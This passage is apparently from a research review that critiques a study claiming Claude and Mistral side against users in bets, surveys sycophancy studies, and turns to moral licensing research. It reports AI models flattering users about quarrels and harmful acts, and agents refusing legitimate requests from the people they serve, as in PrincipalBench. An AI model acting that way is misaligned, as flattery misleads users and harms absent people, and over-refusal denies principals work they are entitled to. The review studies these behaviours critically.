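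If the lean is an artefact of wording or labels, it should shrink or change sign when the wording changes but the stakes don't. A researcher could reverse the options, or replace "You" and "Friend" with two neutral letters and swap the letters halfway through. Another test is to ask the model which answer is correct and work out the winner from that. Allowing the model to reply "neither" and counting those replies separately would show how much of the lean comes from refusals.

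### Where the explanations part

| Question | Compensation | Fair weighing | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lean grow when the friend's loss grows relative to the user's? | Hardly | Yes, on uncertain questions | No |
| Do users who are plainly right lose their bets? | Yes, if the push is strong | No | Only if the label bias is strong or the model often refuses to choose |
| Does the lean remain if the friends have called off the bet but the prompt still describes it? | Yes | No | Yes, if the labels stay the same |
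| Does the lean survive new labels and a new order of options? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the lean weaker before preference training? | Yes | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

To separate compensation from fair weighing, a researcher would have to increase the friend's loss while keeping the user's the same, for instance by making the friend poorer. Raising the bet alone wouldn't work because it increases both losses. Calling off the bet would leave both a reactive push and a preference for the word "Friend" in place, so the researcher would also have to change the labels to tell these two apart.

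More than one explanation can be true. Mistral's lean might come mostly from labels or luck, and Claude's from a push that began in training. Ben Natan and Tsur could narrow the possibilities by using their existing records to count, for each question, how many replies named the user, the friend or neither. This wouldn't require a new experiment, which matters because several of the models are now out of service. If Claude's errors against the user cluster on about 14 hard questions, that would fit fair weighing or a weak push. If the errors also occur on questions that Claude answered correctly every time when nobody had bet, a strong push or a bias in the labels becomes more likely.

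## Whether the friend's loss caused the reversal

Calling the result "moral remorse" implies that Claude and Mistral turned against their users because a friend stood to lose a bet. Ben Natan and Tsur infer this because both models leaned toward the friend when the prompt described a bet, but neither did when the user just asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?". That would be good evidence if the prompts differed only in the bet, but they differ in several other ways.

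### What else changed when the bet disappeared

| | Bet between user and friend | "Am I right?" and "Is my friend right?" |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone lose a bet? | Yes | No |
| Answers in the prompt | Two, one right and one wrong | One, either right or wrong |
| Task | Pick a winner | Confirm or reject an answer |
| Possible replies | "You" or "Friend" | "Yes" or "No" |
| Form of the answers | Full claims, without the question | An answer to a question that the prompt also contains |
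| Measure of the lean | The user's wins in one set of prompts | The difference in yes answers between two sets |

Any of these could affect the result, including the number of answers. In Parikh's study of everyday choices, models agreed that a cat name such as Luna was the better choice 48 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned no alternative, but 31 percent of the time when it also mentioned Willow. Nobody lost anything in either version. Choosing a cat's name isn't a factual question, and the drop affected both names alike, so this doesn't show that a second answer pushes a model toward the friend. But models seem to agree more readily when the prompt mentions no rival answer, which gives the user an advantage in "Am I right?" that she doesn't have in the bet. The change of task may also matter, because the wording of the comparison question can determine whether a model seems to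 favour its user or resist her.

A better test would vary the bet and the format separately.

| | With a bet | Without a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, reply "You" or "Friend" | Claude and Mistral lean toward the friend | Not tested |
| One answer, reply "Yes" or "No" | Not tested | No lean toward the friend |

If the friend's loss causes the lean, the lean should appear whenever a friend loses, whatever the format. If the format causes it, it should appear in that format whether or not a friend loses. Ben Natan and Tsur tested only the case with both factors and the case with neither, and their results fit both explanations.

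The top right cell would take only a small change to the existing prompt. "My friend and I had a bet" would become "My friend and I disagreed", and "Who wins the bet?" would become "Who is right?". The friend may still lose face if he loses the argument, but he won't lose money. The existing prompts also leave out the size of the bet, so the results can't show whether a bigger loss produces a bigger lean.

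### Disputes without a bet

The closest published work to that missing cell is Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 60 disputes about matters such as overhanging trees, loans and child custody, with an account from each side. The model read both accounts, one labelled as the user's and the other as "theirs", and had to answer "You" or "Them". Christian and Mazor swapped the labels and the order, so each account belonged to the user in half of the prompts.

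They tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and both favoured the user on average. Moving the user from one side of a dispute to the other changed GPT-4.1's log odds of backing a given side by 9.3. In a dispute the model would otherwise find even, this gives the user's side odds of about 100 to 1. Qwen favoured the user more strongly, and did so in all 60 disputes, whereas GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

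So a choice between two accounts, with "You" as one of the possible replies, doesn't turn every model against its user. The presence of someone who stands to lose doesn't either, since the other side in a custody dispute has a great deal to lose. But neither of these models came from Anthropic or Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had also leaned toward the user in the bet. Claude and Mistral might differ from these two models in the disputes too.

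They also found that GPT-4.1's average lean reversed, from +9.3 to −5.9, when they added an instruction to the prompt not to be sycophantic or biased toward the user. The accounts, labels and losses were unchanged, so a model's lean can reverse even when the other person stands to lose just as much.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, varied the stakes directly. They gave 14 open models about 42,600 factual questions, each with a right or wrong answer suggested in one of 21 ways. Some prompts added that the reply would be used for a very important project, and others that the user was just curious. The difference changed accuracy by at most four percentage points. This suggests that merely mentioning stakes has little effect, but nobody other than the user stood to lose in these prompts.

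In the same experiment, models sometimes went against a correct suggestion even though no one would have lost out if they had agreed. When a model had answered a question correctly on its own, a wrong suggestion led it to a wrong answer 19.5 percent of the time, and a correct suggestion did so 4.5 percent of the time. Some of Claude's errors against users who were right may likewise have had nothing to do with the friend's loss, though the questions and models differ too much to say how many.

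A limited search in December 2026 found no rerun of the bet on models released that year, so it is apparently still unknown whether newer versions of Claude and Mistral lean toward the friend.

### Who is speaking

Ben Natan and Tsur liken their no-bet results to what Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) found in debates in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, but the two findings are barely related. Hong and colleagues gave a model a position to defend, had the user disagree in the same words every turn, and counted how many of five turns passed before the model gave up its position. The third person was the model itself, which the prompt told to reason as someone called Andrew. The experiment didn't compare a user's claim with a friend's. As *FIGS* (2026), a later test of sycophancy in longer conversations, points out, the user in these debates never makes a claim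 of their own, so the model has nothing to endorse.

The 63.8 percent reduction in sycophancy that Hong and colleagues report matches the result for one small Qwen model. That model held its position for 0.83 turns with an ordinary prompt and 4.02 turns as Andrew, a gain of 3.19 turns out of five. Two of the four models from the bet experiment were also tested and hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 4.67 to 4.83 turns and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 4.47 to 4.74, but both started near the maximum and had little room to improve.

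Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, also varied the model's own viewpoint. Eight models judged whether a reply would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion online. In one condition the model played that person, and in the other it played an observer. All eight were harder to persuade as observers. This result also concerns the model's role, whereas the bet concerns whose claim the model is judging.

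Two other studies did change who holds the claim. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that first-person claims drew more sycophancy than third-person ones, whether the person making the claim was a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don’t Tell*, found a similar but small effect when they compared "I believe" with "the user believes" in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both results fit what happened with "Am I right?". They also make the word "I" an unlikely cause of the lean toward the friend, since any effect it had should have favored the user.

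The form of the request mattered much more. Dubois and colleagues started from 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and rewrote each as a set of statements, beliefs and convictions. Models showed almost no sycophancy when answering the plain questions and a good deal when answering the rewritten versions. On the scale of their statistical model, the gap between questions and the other forms was about 3.5, compared with 0.2 for the gap between "I" and "the user". In both the bet and "Am I right?", a claim is followed by a question, so this result doesn't predict which of them should favour the user more. But it is a reason to distrust any comparison where the form of the request changes along with the thing under study.

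### Replies that name nobody

Ben Natan and Tsur don't explain how they scored replies that named neither bettor. If they counted such replies as "not the user", that alone would create a tilt against the user. For example, a judge who is never wrong but declines to rule on 10 of 100 bets could appear to favor the friend.

| | User is right (50 bets) | User is wrong (50 bets) | All bets |
|---|---|---|---|
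| Names the user | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Names the friend | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Names nobody | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The user and the friend each have 45 wins, so each scores 45 − 50 = −5. The user's score alone would misleadingly suggest a tilt against her. The error rates would also mislead, because refusing to rule for the user looks like an error against her when she is right and a correct verdict when she is wrong.

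How often models refuse varies widely. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked an older Llama model to choose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. The model was supposed to answer with one of two short labels, but about 20 percent of its replies didn't clearly choose either, and Oh and Demberg excluded them from the analysis. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of two people a text supported, if either, and fewer than 0.04 percent of the answers were uninterpretable. A factual bet is probably closer to the second case, since it gives a model less reason to refuse.

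The bet between two friends gives a better estimate for Claude. Refusals could account for its whole tilt of −6.9 points only if Claude had refused in about 14 percent of the bets between user and friend. Between two friends it showed no significant lean, so its count over 10,000 trials was within about 130 of the expected 5,000. If refusals counted against one of the friends in the same way, a refusal rate above 2.6 percent should have produced a significant lean. A slight preference for the last speaker could have hidden some refusals. Claude's preference was about 1.3 points in the bet between user and friend, and allowing for that raises the limit to about 5 percent. Refusals at that rate would explain only 2.5 of the 6.9 points.

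This reply is good but incomplete, because Claude may have refused more often when one of the bettors was the user. It also doesn't work for Mistral, which did lean toward the second friend. That lean could hide refusals or partly consist of them, depending on which friend's wins Ben Natan and Tsur counted.

Future tests can avoid the problem by giving refusals their own category. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets models answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", and reports uncertain answers separately from wrong ones.

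### What "You" refers to

If a model sometimes took "You" to mean itself, "Friend" would be the only bettor it could name. As with refusals, this misreading would be enough to produce Claude's tilt if it happened in about 14 percent of trials.

Labels can affect answers this much, but whether they do depends on the model. When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the Llama model's apparent moral preferences often reversed. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement with "right?" vanished, which suggests that part of it was a habit of saying yes. Ryu and colleagues used texts that supported options A and B equally often, but Llama 3.1 8B chose B for 29.7 percent of them and A for 15.1 percent. GPT-5.4 chose the two almost equally often.

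A pronoun can also change how a model interprets the task. The strongest wording that Seo and colleagues tried was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 28 percent, 29 points below the models' accuracy with no suggestion. The drop may not reflect flattery, since a model could reasonably read the question as a request to repeat what "we" think.

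The main evidence that Claude and Mistral didn't misread the labels is that other models handled the same labels well enough to favour the user. GPT-4o and Gemini did so with "You" and "Friend", and GPT-4.1 and Qwen did so with "You" and "Them". If misreading caused the reversal, Claude and Mistral would have to be unusually prone to it. Testing the bets with neutral letters would settle the question. Christian and Mazor already used labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" to hide which side was the user's, but here the prompt would also have to state which letter stood for the user.

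### Disputed answers

Because the bettors swap answers, a disputed official answer or a false belief makes the user lose as many bets as it helps her win. The same holds when a model is unsure. If it prefers the official answer with probability *q* regardless of who gives it, the user wins with probability *q* when she gives that answer and 1 − *q* when her friend does, which averages one half.

Disputed answers can still enlarge a bias toward the friend, even though they don't explain its direction. A slight bias makes little difference when *q* is close to 0 or 1, but it can decide the verdict when *q* is close to one half. The same model might therefore favor the friend more on a question about the happiest place on earth than on one about the height of Everest, so the size of the measured bias depends partly on the choice of questions.

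### A hundred questions, not 20,000

Ben Natan and Tsur's significance test treats a model's 20,000 replies as independent. If they were, the standard error (how far chance alone is likely to move a result) would be only 0.35 points, and even GPT-4o's tilt of +3.0 would be more than eight standard errors from zero.

But the 50 repeats of each prompt are far from independent. When Seo and colleagues ran 268 questions five times, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, they got identical outputs every time. The repeats in the bet experiment weren't all identical. If they had been, each of the 100 questions would have contributed either one point or none, and the percentages for the four prompt versions would all be whole numbers. Claude's was 81.64 percent, so at least one question got mixed verdicts.

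*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the repeated replies to each question, then calculating the standard error from the differences between questions. Similar corrections matter when questions come in related groups. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

For the bet, each question would get one score, the share of its 200 replies that name the user minus one half. Ben Natan and Tsur don't publish these scores, so the spread of the scores is unknown. If their standard deviation were 0.15, an illustrative value, dividing it by the square root of the 100 questions would give a standard error of 0.015, or 1.5 points. That is about four times the standard error for independent replies. A 95 percent range would then extend 2.9 points on either side of the tilt.

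The published error rates also limit the spread, which is greatest if each error happens in every repeat and no question produces errors in both directions. In that case, the standard deviation would be about 0.22 for Claude, 0.23 for Mistral, 0.24 for Gemini and 0.30 for GPT-4o.

| | Net tilt, in points | 95% range if the standard deviation is 0.15 | 95% range with the largest possible spread |
|---|---|---|---|
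| Claude | −6.9 | −9.9 to −4.0 | −11.2 to −2.7 |
| Mistral | −4.7 | −7.7 to −1.8 | −9.2 to −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | +3.0 | +0.1 to +6.0 | −2.9 to +8.9 |
| Gemini | +6.1 | +3.2 to +9.0 | +1.4 to +10.8 |

With the assumed spread, the ranges for Claude, Mistral and Gemini clearly exclude zero. GPT-4o's range barely excludes it, and its tilt would fail the stricter one percent threshold that Ben Natan and Tsur used. With the largest possible spread, only Claude's and Gemini's tilts are reasonably secure. Mistral's range also barely excludes zero, but the ranges are approximate, so they fit the earlier estimate that chance could explain Mistral's tilt but probably not Claude's.

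The "Am I right?" results are also less certain than they appear, because they come from the same 100 questions and the same kind of test. This weakens the evidence for the other half of the reversal, the lean toward the user when there is no bet. In one of the two models, that lean wasn't significant even when every repeat was counted as new evidence.

A rerun could settle much more with fewer prompts. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, though some don't suit a bet because both answers could be true. Running 400 of them ten times in each of the four versions would take 16,000 prompts per model and roughly halve the standard error. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because a model that is 51 percent sure of an answer may then give it every time. At an ordinary temperature, ten repeats would show which verdicts were close and whether the friend's advantage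 appeared only in those.

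## Whether models hold back when advice to the user hurts someone else

If Claude and Mistral leaned toward the friend in the bet because the friend stood to lose, they should also hold back when a user wants support for something that hurts a partner, a relative or a colleague. The person harmed by a flattering answer is usually not there to object. The evidence on advice mostly contradicts this prediction, since models often approve of what their users have done even when it hurt someone.

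### Approval compared with human judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which also judged the bets. GPT-4o labelled each open-ended reply as explicitly endorsing what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly objecting to it, or doing neither. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsing replies among those that took a position.

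| Requests | People's endorsement rate | Models' average endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers blamed the writer | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts | Not measured | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues write that models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do, but the gap is 49 percentage points. On general advice, models endorsed the user more than twice as often as newspaper-style columnists or the writers of top-voted Reddit replies did.

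The posts in the second row come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and they cleared the writer about half the time. When they could answer freely, the endorsement rate was 56 percent. Readers had blamed every one of these writers, so a model could err only in the user's favor.

The statements in the third row cover 20 kinds of harm. In one, a person considers lying about having sent documents, and in another, a person considers pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work before submitting it. The 47 percent is an average over all 20 kinds, so it isn't a rate for deception or for harm to others. About half of the statements fall under headings that plainly involve other people, such as relational harm, rudeness and deception. About a quarter mainly concern the speaker,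 under headings such as self-harm and health risks.

Models explicitly endorsed the harmful act in only about 10 percent of replies, so the figure does not mean that they approved of nearly half of these acts. They explicitly objected in about 12 percent and did neither in 77 percent. These percentages combine the counts for each model listed in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study. GPT-5 took a position in only 8 percent of its replies. The replies that did neither include both neutral remarks and replies that helped the user without comment, and human annotators couldn't reliably tell these apart.

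### What approval does to the person left out

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either cleared or blamed them, then wrote a message to the other person. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

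| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, approving reply compared with critical reply | +2.04 points | +1.53 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 points | −1.03 points | −0.49 points |

Of the people who had read a critical reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one. Flattery can therefore harm the absent person, if only by making an apology less likely.

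These figures compare two extremes. For the real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They didn't include a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference could therefore come from the approving chatbot making people more stubborn, the critical one making them more contrite, or both.

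The critical chatbot is also a reasonable stand-in for an assistant that always sides against its user. Cheng and colleagues had asked for conflicts in which either side might have a case, so the chatbot presumably blamed some people who had done nothing wrong. Participants didn't seem to notice either chatbot's bias. In written comments, about 7 percent of those who talked to the approving chatbot called it objective or unbiased, as did about 8 percent of those who talked to the critical one. An assistant that overcorrected could probably persuade some users to apologize when they had done nothing wrong.

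### The same quarrel told from each side

A model that clears a user whom Reddit blamed might just have different morals from Reddit. To account for this, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested models on both sides of the same story. They took 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the writer and another person was clearly at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from that other person's point of view. A model with any consistent moral view should clear one narrator and blame the other. On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of the pairs.

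ELEPHANT's main score counts only these double acquittals, but Cheng and colleagues also report the other outcomes, so readers can check for errors against the user.

| | Cleared only the narrator in the right | Cleared both | Blamed both | Cleared only the narrator in the wrong | No clear verdict on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 22% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 40% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
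| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 15% | 27% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 27% | 15% | 4% | 3% | 51% |
| Mistral Small | 11% | 67% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Average of all 11 models | 24% | 48% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

Clearing both narrators is an error in the user's favor, and blaming both is an error against the user. As in the bet, the tilt is half the difference between the two error rates, so clearing only the wrong narrator, which is one error of each kind, doesn't change it. The tilt averages about +21 points, far more than any model's tilt toward the user in the bet.

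Gemini and Claude have the same headline score of 15 percent, but Gemini blamed both narrators nearly twice as often as it cleared both. Its tilt of −6 points makes it anti-sycophantic on this test, which the headline score doesn't show. This Gemini was older than the one that favoured its users in the bet, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the bet study, it leaned 6.9 points against its users, siding with the friend more clearly than any other model did. In the quarrels studied here, it leaned toward its users by about 5.5 points, or about twice that excluding pairs without clear verdicts. Half of its pairs had no clear verdict, so the size of the lean is uncertain, but the model did not generally side with the other person.

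The rewritten stories are the weak point of the test. A story told by the person at fault may leave out or soften the worst facts, so a model that clears the narrator may be judging correctly on what it has read. GPT-4o was also instructed to turn "Am I the asshole" into a question about whether the other person was. If a rewritten post ended that way, a "not the asshole" verdict would go against the narrator but still count as flattery. Most of the rewritten posts that Cheng and colleagues print do ask about the narrator, so this problem probably affects a minority of pairs.

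### Claude's advice in real conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines Claude's replies to real users who asked for advice. Anthropic sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users, which left about 639,000. A classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, and staff checked a small number by hand.

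The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12 percent of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In one common pattern, Claude had only the user's account but agreed outright that a partner or other absent person was in the wrong, so the harm to that person evidently didn't stop it from agreeing.

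Anthropic points to two likely causes of the high rate in relationship conversations, pushback and one-sided accounts. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9 percent of the others. Users pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent elsewhere. But if pushback adds nine percentage points to the risk of sycophancy, six more cases of it per hundred conversations would raise the rate by only about half a point, which is little of the difference. One-sided accounts may explain more, though Anthropic doesn't measure their effect separately.

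Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back or gave a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The model in training produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which an older Claude had already flattered the user. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was less sycophantic in other areas too. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so the new training data may not explain all of the improvement.

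This study didn't measure unfair harshness toward users. The grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. A reply that wrongly took the partner's side could pass on nearly all of these. The follow-up test has the same limitation, because every conversation in it began with Claude being too agreeable. Sycophancy fell by half, but that could mean either that Claude's judgment improved or that it now defends absent partners whether or not they deserve it.

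In one encouraging example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts elsewhere in the conversation. That answer separates what the user got right from what they got wrong. To find out how typical it is, Anthropic would need to collect conversations in which the user is right and the partner is at fault, and count how often Claude blames the user anyway.

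*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) gives a reason to run that check. The researchers trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles and reports about the people who use AI. The copy trained on descriptions of mostly exploitative users scored lowest for sycophancy on 300 requests for advice. It also attributed bad intentions to the user in 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. The researchers built in this distrust on purpose, so the result isn't evidence about Opus 4.7 in particular, but it shows that a model can flatter less because it attributes worse intentions to its users.

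### Refusals and self-sacrifice

Assistants can also let their users down by refusing to help. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. The agent works for one person, the principal, while talking to another whose interests may conflict with the principal's. For example, it might sell a car for an owner who would accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know. The agent fails if it reveals the figure or gives in to pressure. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request, such as the owner asking for a summary of her own notes.

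Li and Shi tested 13 models and found a wide gap between two groups, with one model, GLM-4.6, in between at 46 percent.

| | Selective group (9 models) | Over-refusing group (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.5-27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | At most 19.5% | 54% to 75% |
| Refused a legitimate request | 14% of trials | 67% of trials |
| Leaked private information | 12% of trials | 3% of trials |

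A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the models that refused too often as more loyal. GPT-5 failed in 63 percent of trials even without Li and Shi's instructions about loyalty, so those instructions don't fully explain the refusals.

There is little reason to call this siding with the third party, since a buyer gains nothing when an agent refuses to summarise the seller's notes. Li and Shi also didn't test the same models on similar tasks with no other party involved, so the models may just be cautious in general. In ELEPHANT, GPT-5 was far more likely to clear both narrators than to blame both, which suggests that a model that flatters users when giving advice can still fail them when acting for them.

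One of Li and Shi's smaller experiments comes closer to reactive compensation. Their prompt told the agent to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger. In 9 of 12 cases designed to expose mistakes, the agent refused the principal's own requests, apparently because it mistook the principal for the stranger. Labelling each message with its sender reduced the refusals to 3. However, both parties in these tests were scripts or other models, and real people may confuse an agent in different ways.

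A 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gives a more direct sign that models lean toward others. Dolan (2025) describes it in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The researchers gave four models and 285 Americans nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models chose the altruistic option more often than the people did. Two of the four, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, belong to the same families as models that flatter users about their quarrels.

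A model that favors more altruism than the average person shows isn't necessarily making an error at the user's expense, because these problems have no agreed right answer and people may give too little. The problems are also explicit that the group will suffer if the person acts selfishly, whereas a user describing a fight with her sister rarely says that acting selfishly would hurt someone else.

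Cheung and colleagues found another bias that complicates the studies of advice. In moral dilemmas, the models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before, and people didn't. This bias can favor the user, as when the model answers "no" to "Was I wrong to shout at her?", or go against the user, as when it answers "no" to "May I keep the deposit?" It appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot but not in the version without that training. Some apparent flattery and some apparent harshness may therefore come from a preference for the word "no" that chatbot training introduced.

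### Why advice may differ from a bet

In the bet, the prompt gives the friend's answer in full, next to the user's. In a request for advice, the model learns the absent person's side only from the user, who may not know it or may prefer to leave it out. A careful judge would discount a one-sided story, since people in the wrong also tell stories that make them look right. But even with an account from each party, GPT-4.1 still strongly favoured its users in Christian and Mazor's disputes.

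A bet also has an answer that the model may have learned. If a user claims that Kilimanjaro is taller than Everest, the model has evidence that she is wrong. It has no such evidence about whether a wedding guest was rude, so its judgment can depend on how the user tells the story. Even a slight tendency to please the user would affect that judgment more than it would affect an answer to a factual question.

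A model giving advice can comfort one person without openly ruling against the other, whereas the bet forces it to name a winner and a loser. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that the models in the *Science* study rarely told users they were "right" and often expressed approval in neutral, academic language. When a man asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with a genuine desire to understand the relationship, without mentioning what the girlfriend lost.

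The compensation explanation, which assumes that a visible loser triggers a push against the user, fits both of Claude's results. The push would appear in the bet but not in most advice, where nobody openly loses. A bias tied to the words "You" and "Friend" would fit just as well, because the advice studies didn't use those labels. The results fit less well with the idea that Claude gives other people's interests extra weight wherever they are at stake, because such a model should have been especially reluctant to clear the person at fault in a quarrel.

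### How far a cost to others moves models

In the preprint's counts, all 11 models endorsed harmful acts less often than the actions described in ordinary requests for advice.

| Endorsement rate among replies that took a position | General advice | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% |
| Mistral Small | 90% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 67% |
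| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% |

The drops range from 24 to 61 points across models. Claude and Gemini hold back much more than GPT-4o. Claude is among the more restrained models on this measure, but it still leans toward the narrator in ELEPHANT's paired stories. Not all of the drop is due to concern for other people, because many of the harmful acts mainly endanger the user and the statements are single sentences taken out of longer posts.

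Models were less approving when the user had done wrong, but so were people, and the gap between them hardly changed. ELEPHANT also scores replies for emotional validation, vague suggestions in place of clear guidance, and acceptance of the user's framing. On these measures together, models exceeded people by 47 points on general advice and by 46 points on posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed.

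None of these studies varied the size of the harm while keeping the request the same, so they can't show whether models take it into account. A test could have a user ask whether she may drop out of a trip with a friend, and vary only whether the friend would lose nothing, a $20 deposit or a $2,000 one. Only a calibrated model would object more to the larger deposit than to the smaller one. The test should also include cases where the user has a plainly good reason, such as a parent in hospital, because only those would reveal a model that sides with the friend too often.

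## Moral licensing and cleansing in people, and how well they replicate

The phrase "moral remorse" suggests that a model behaves like a person with a bad conscience. Psychologists have studied moral cleansing, in which people who have done wrong try to make up for it by being especially good, and moral licensing, in which people who have been good feel entitled to a lapse. Researchers have had trouble reproducing both effects in experiments, especially licensing.

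### Two ways a good deed could excuse a bad one

Licensing and cleansing both fit the idea that people keep a moral balance, which good deeds raise and bad deeds lower. People feel free to behave worse when their balance is high (licensing) and feel they need to behave better when it is low (cleansing). *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* (Reimers, Lasarov and Hoffmann, 2022) describes an imaginary employee who replaces her car trips with an e-bike and then allows herself the meat dish in the canteen more often.

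There are two accounts of how this might work. In the credits account, the e-bike earns the employee moral credit. She still thinks that eating meat is bad for the climate, but she feels that the credit makes up for it. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares such credits to carbon offsets, which compensate for a polluting act without making the act itself less harmful.

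In the credentials account, the good deed changes how people interpret the later act, so it no longer looks wrong. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier study of restaurants with a dress code, where staff were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke the code if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason. The first refusal made the second look like ordinary rule-following.

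The credentials account predicts that a good deed licenses a later act only when that act is open to interpretation and belongs to the same area of life. Having hired a woman might excuse a doubtful remark about women, but not theft. The credits account predicts that the license carries over from one area to another, though its defenders add that people avoid blatant wrongs in the area where they have just done good, because these would make them look like hypocrites.

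### The founding experiments

The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the first well-known licensing experiments in 2001. In one, participants judged five statements about women. Some read blatantly sexist versions, such as "Most women are better off at home taking care of the children", and others read versions that began with "Some women". The blatant versions gave participants more to disagree with, and so more chance to show that they weren't sexist. Everyone then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with contractors, and said whether the job suited one sex better.

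Men who had read the blatant statements expressed a stronger preference for a man than men who had read the milder ones, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.87. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen man from the first group would show a stronger preference than one from the second about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the statements had no effect. Among women, *d* was only 0.10.

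In their second experiment, Monin and Miller had Princeton students choose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best and was a White woman, a Black man or a White man, depending on the group. The other four were always White men. Of the 132 students, 110 chose the best applicant. They then read about either the cement company or a police force with racist officers, and said whether the cement company job suited a man better or whether the police job suited a White person better. Students whose best applicant had been a woman or a Black man favored the man or the White person more than students whose best applicant had been a White man (*d* = 0.44, 95 percent range 0.09 to 0.79).

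Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin tested both licensing and cleansing in 2009. Participants copied nine words and then used them in a story about themselves. Depending on the group, the words were positive words about character, negative ones such as "greedy" and "selfish", or neutral ones such as "book" and "keys". In one experiment, participants could then pledge money to charity. In another, they imagined managing a factory and chose how much of the time to run costly filters that kept toxic gas out of the air. They were told that managers of other factories had agreed to run theirs 60 percent of the time.

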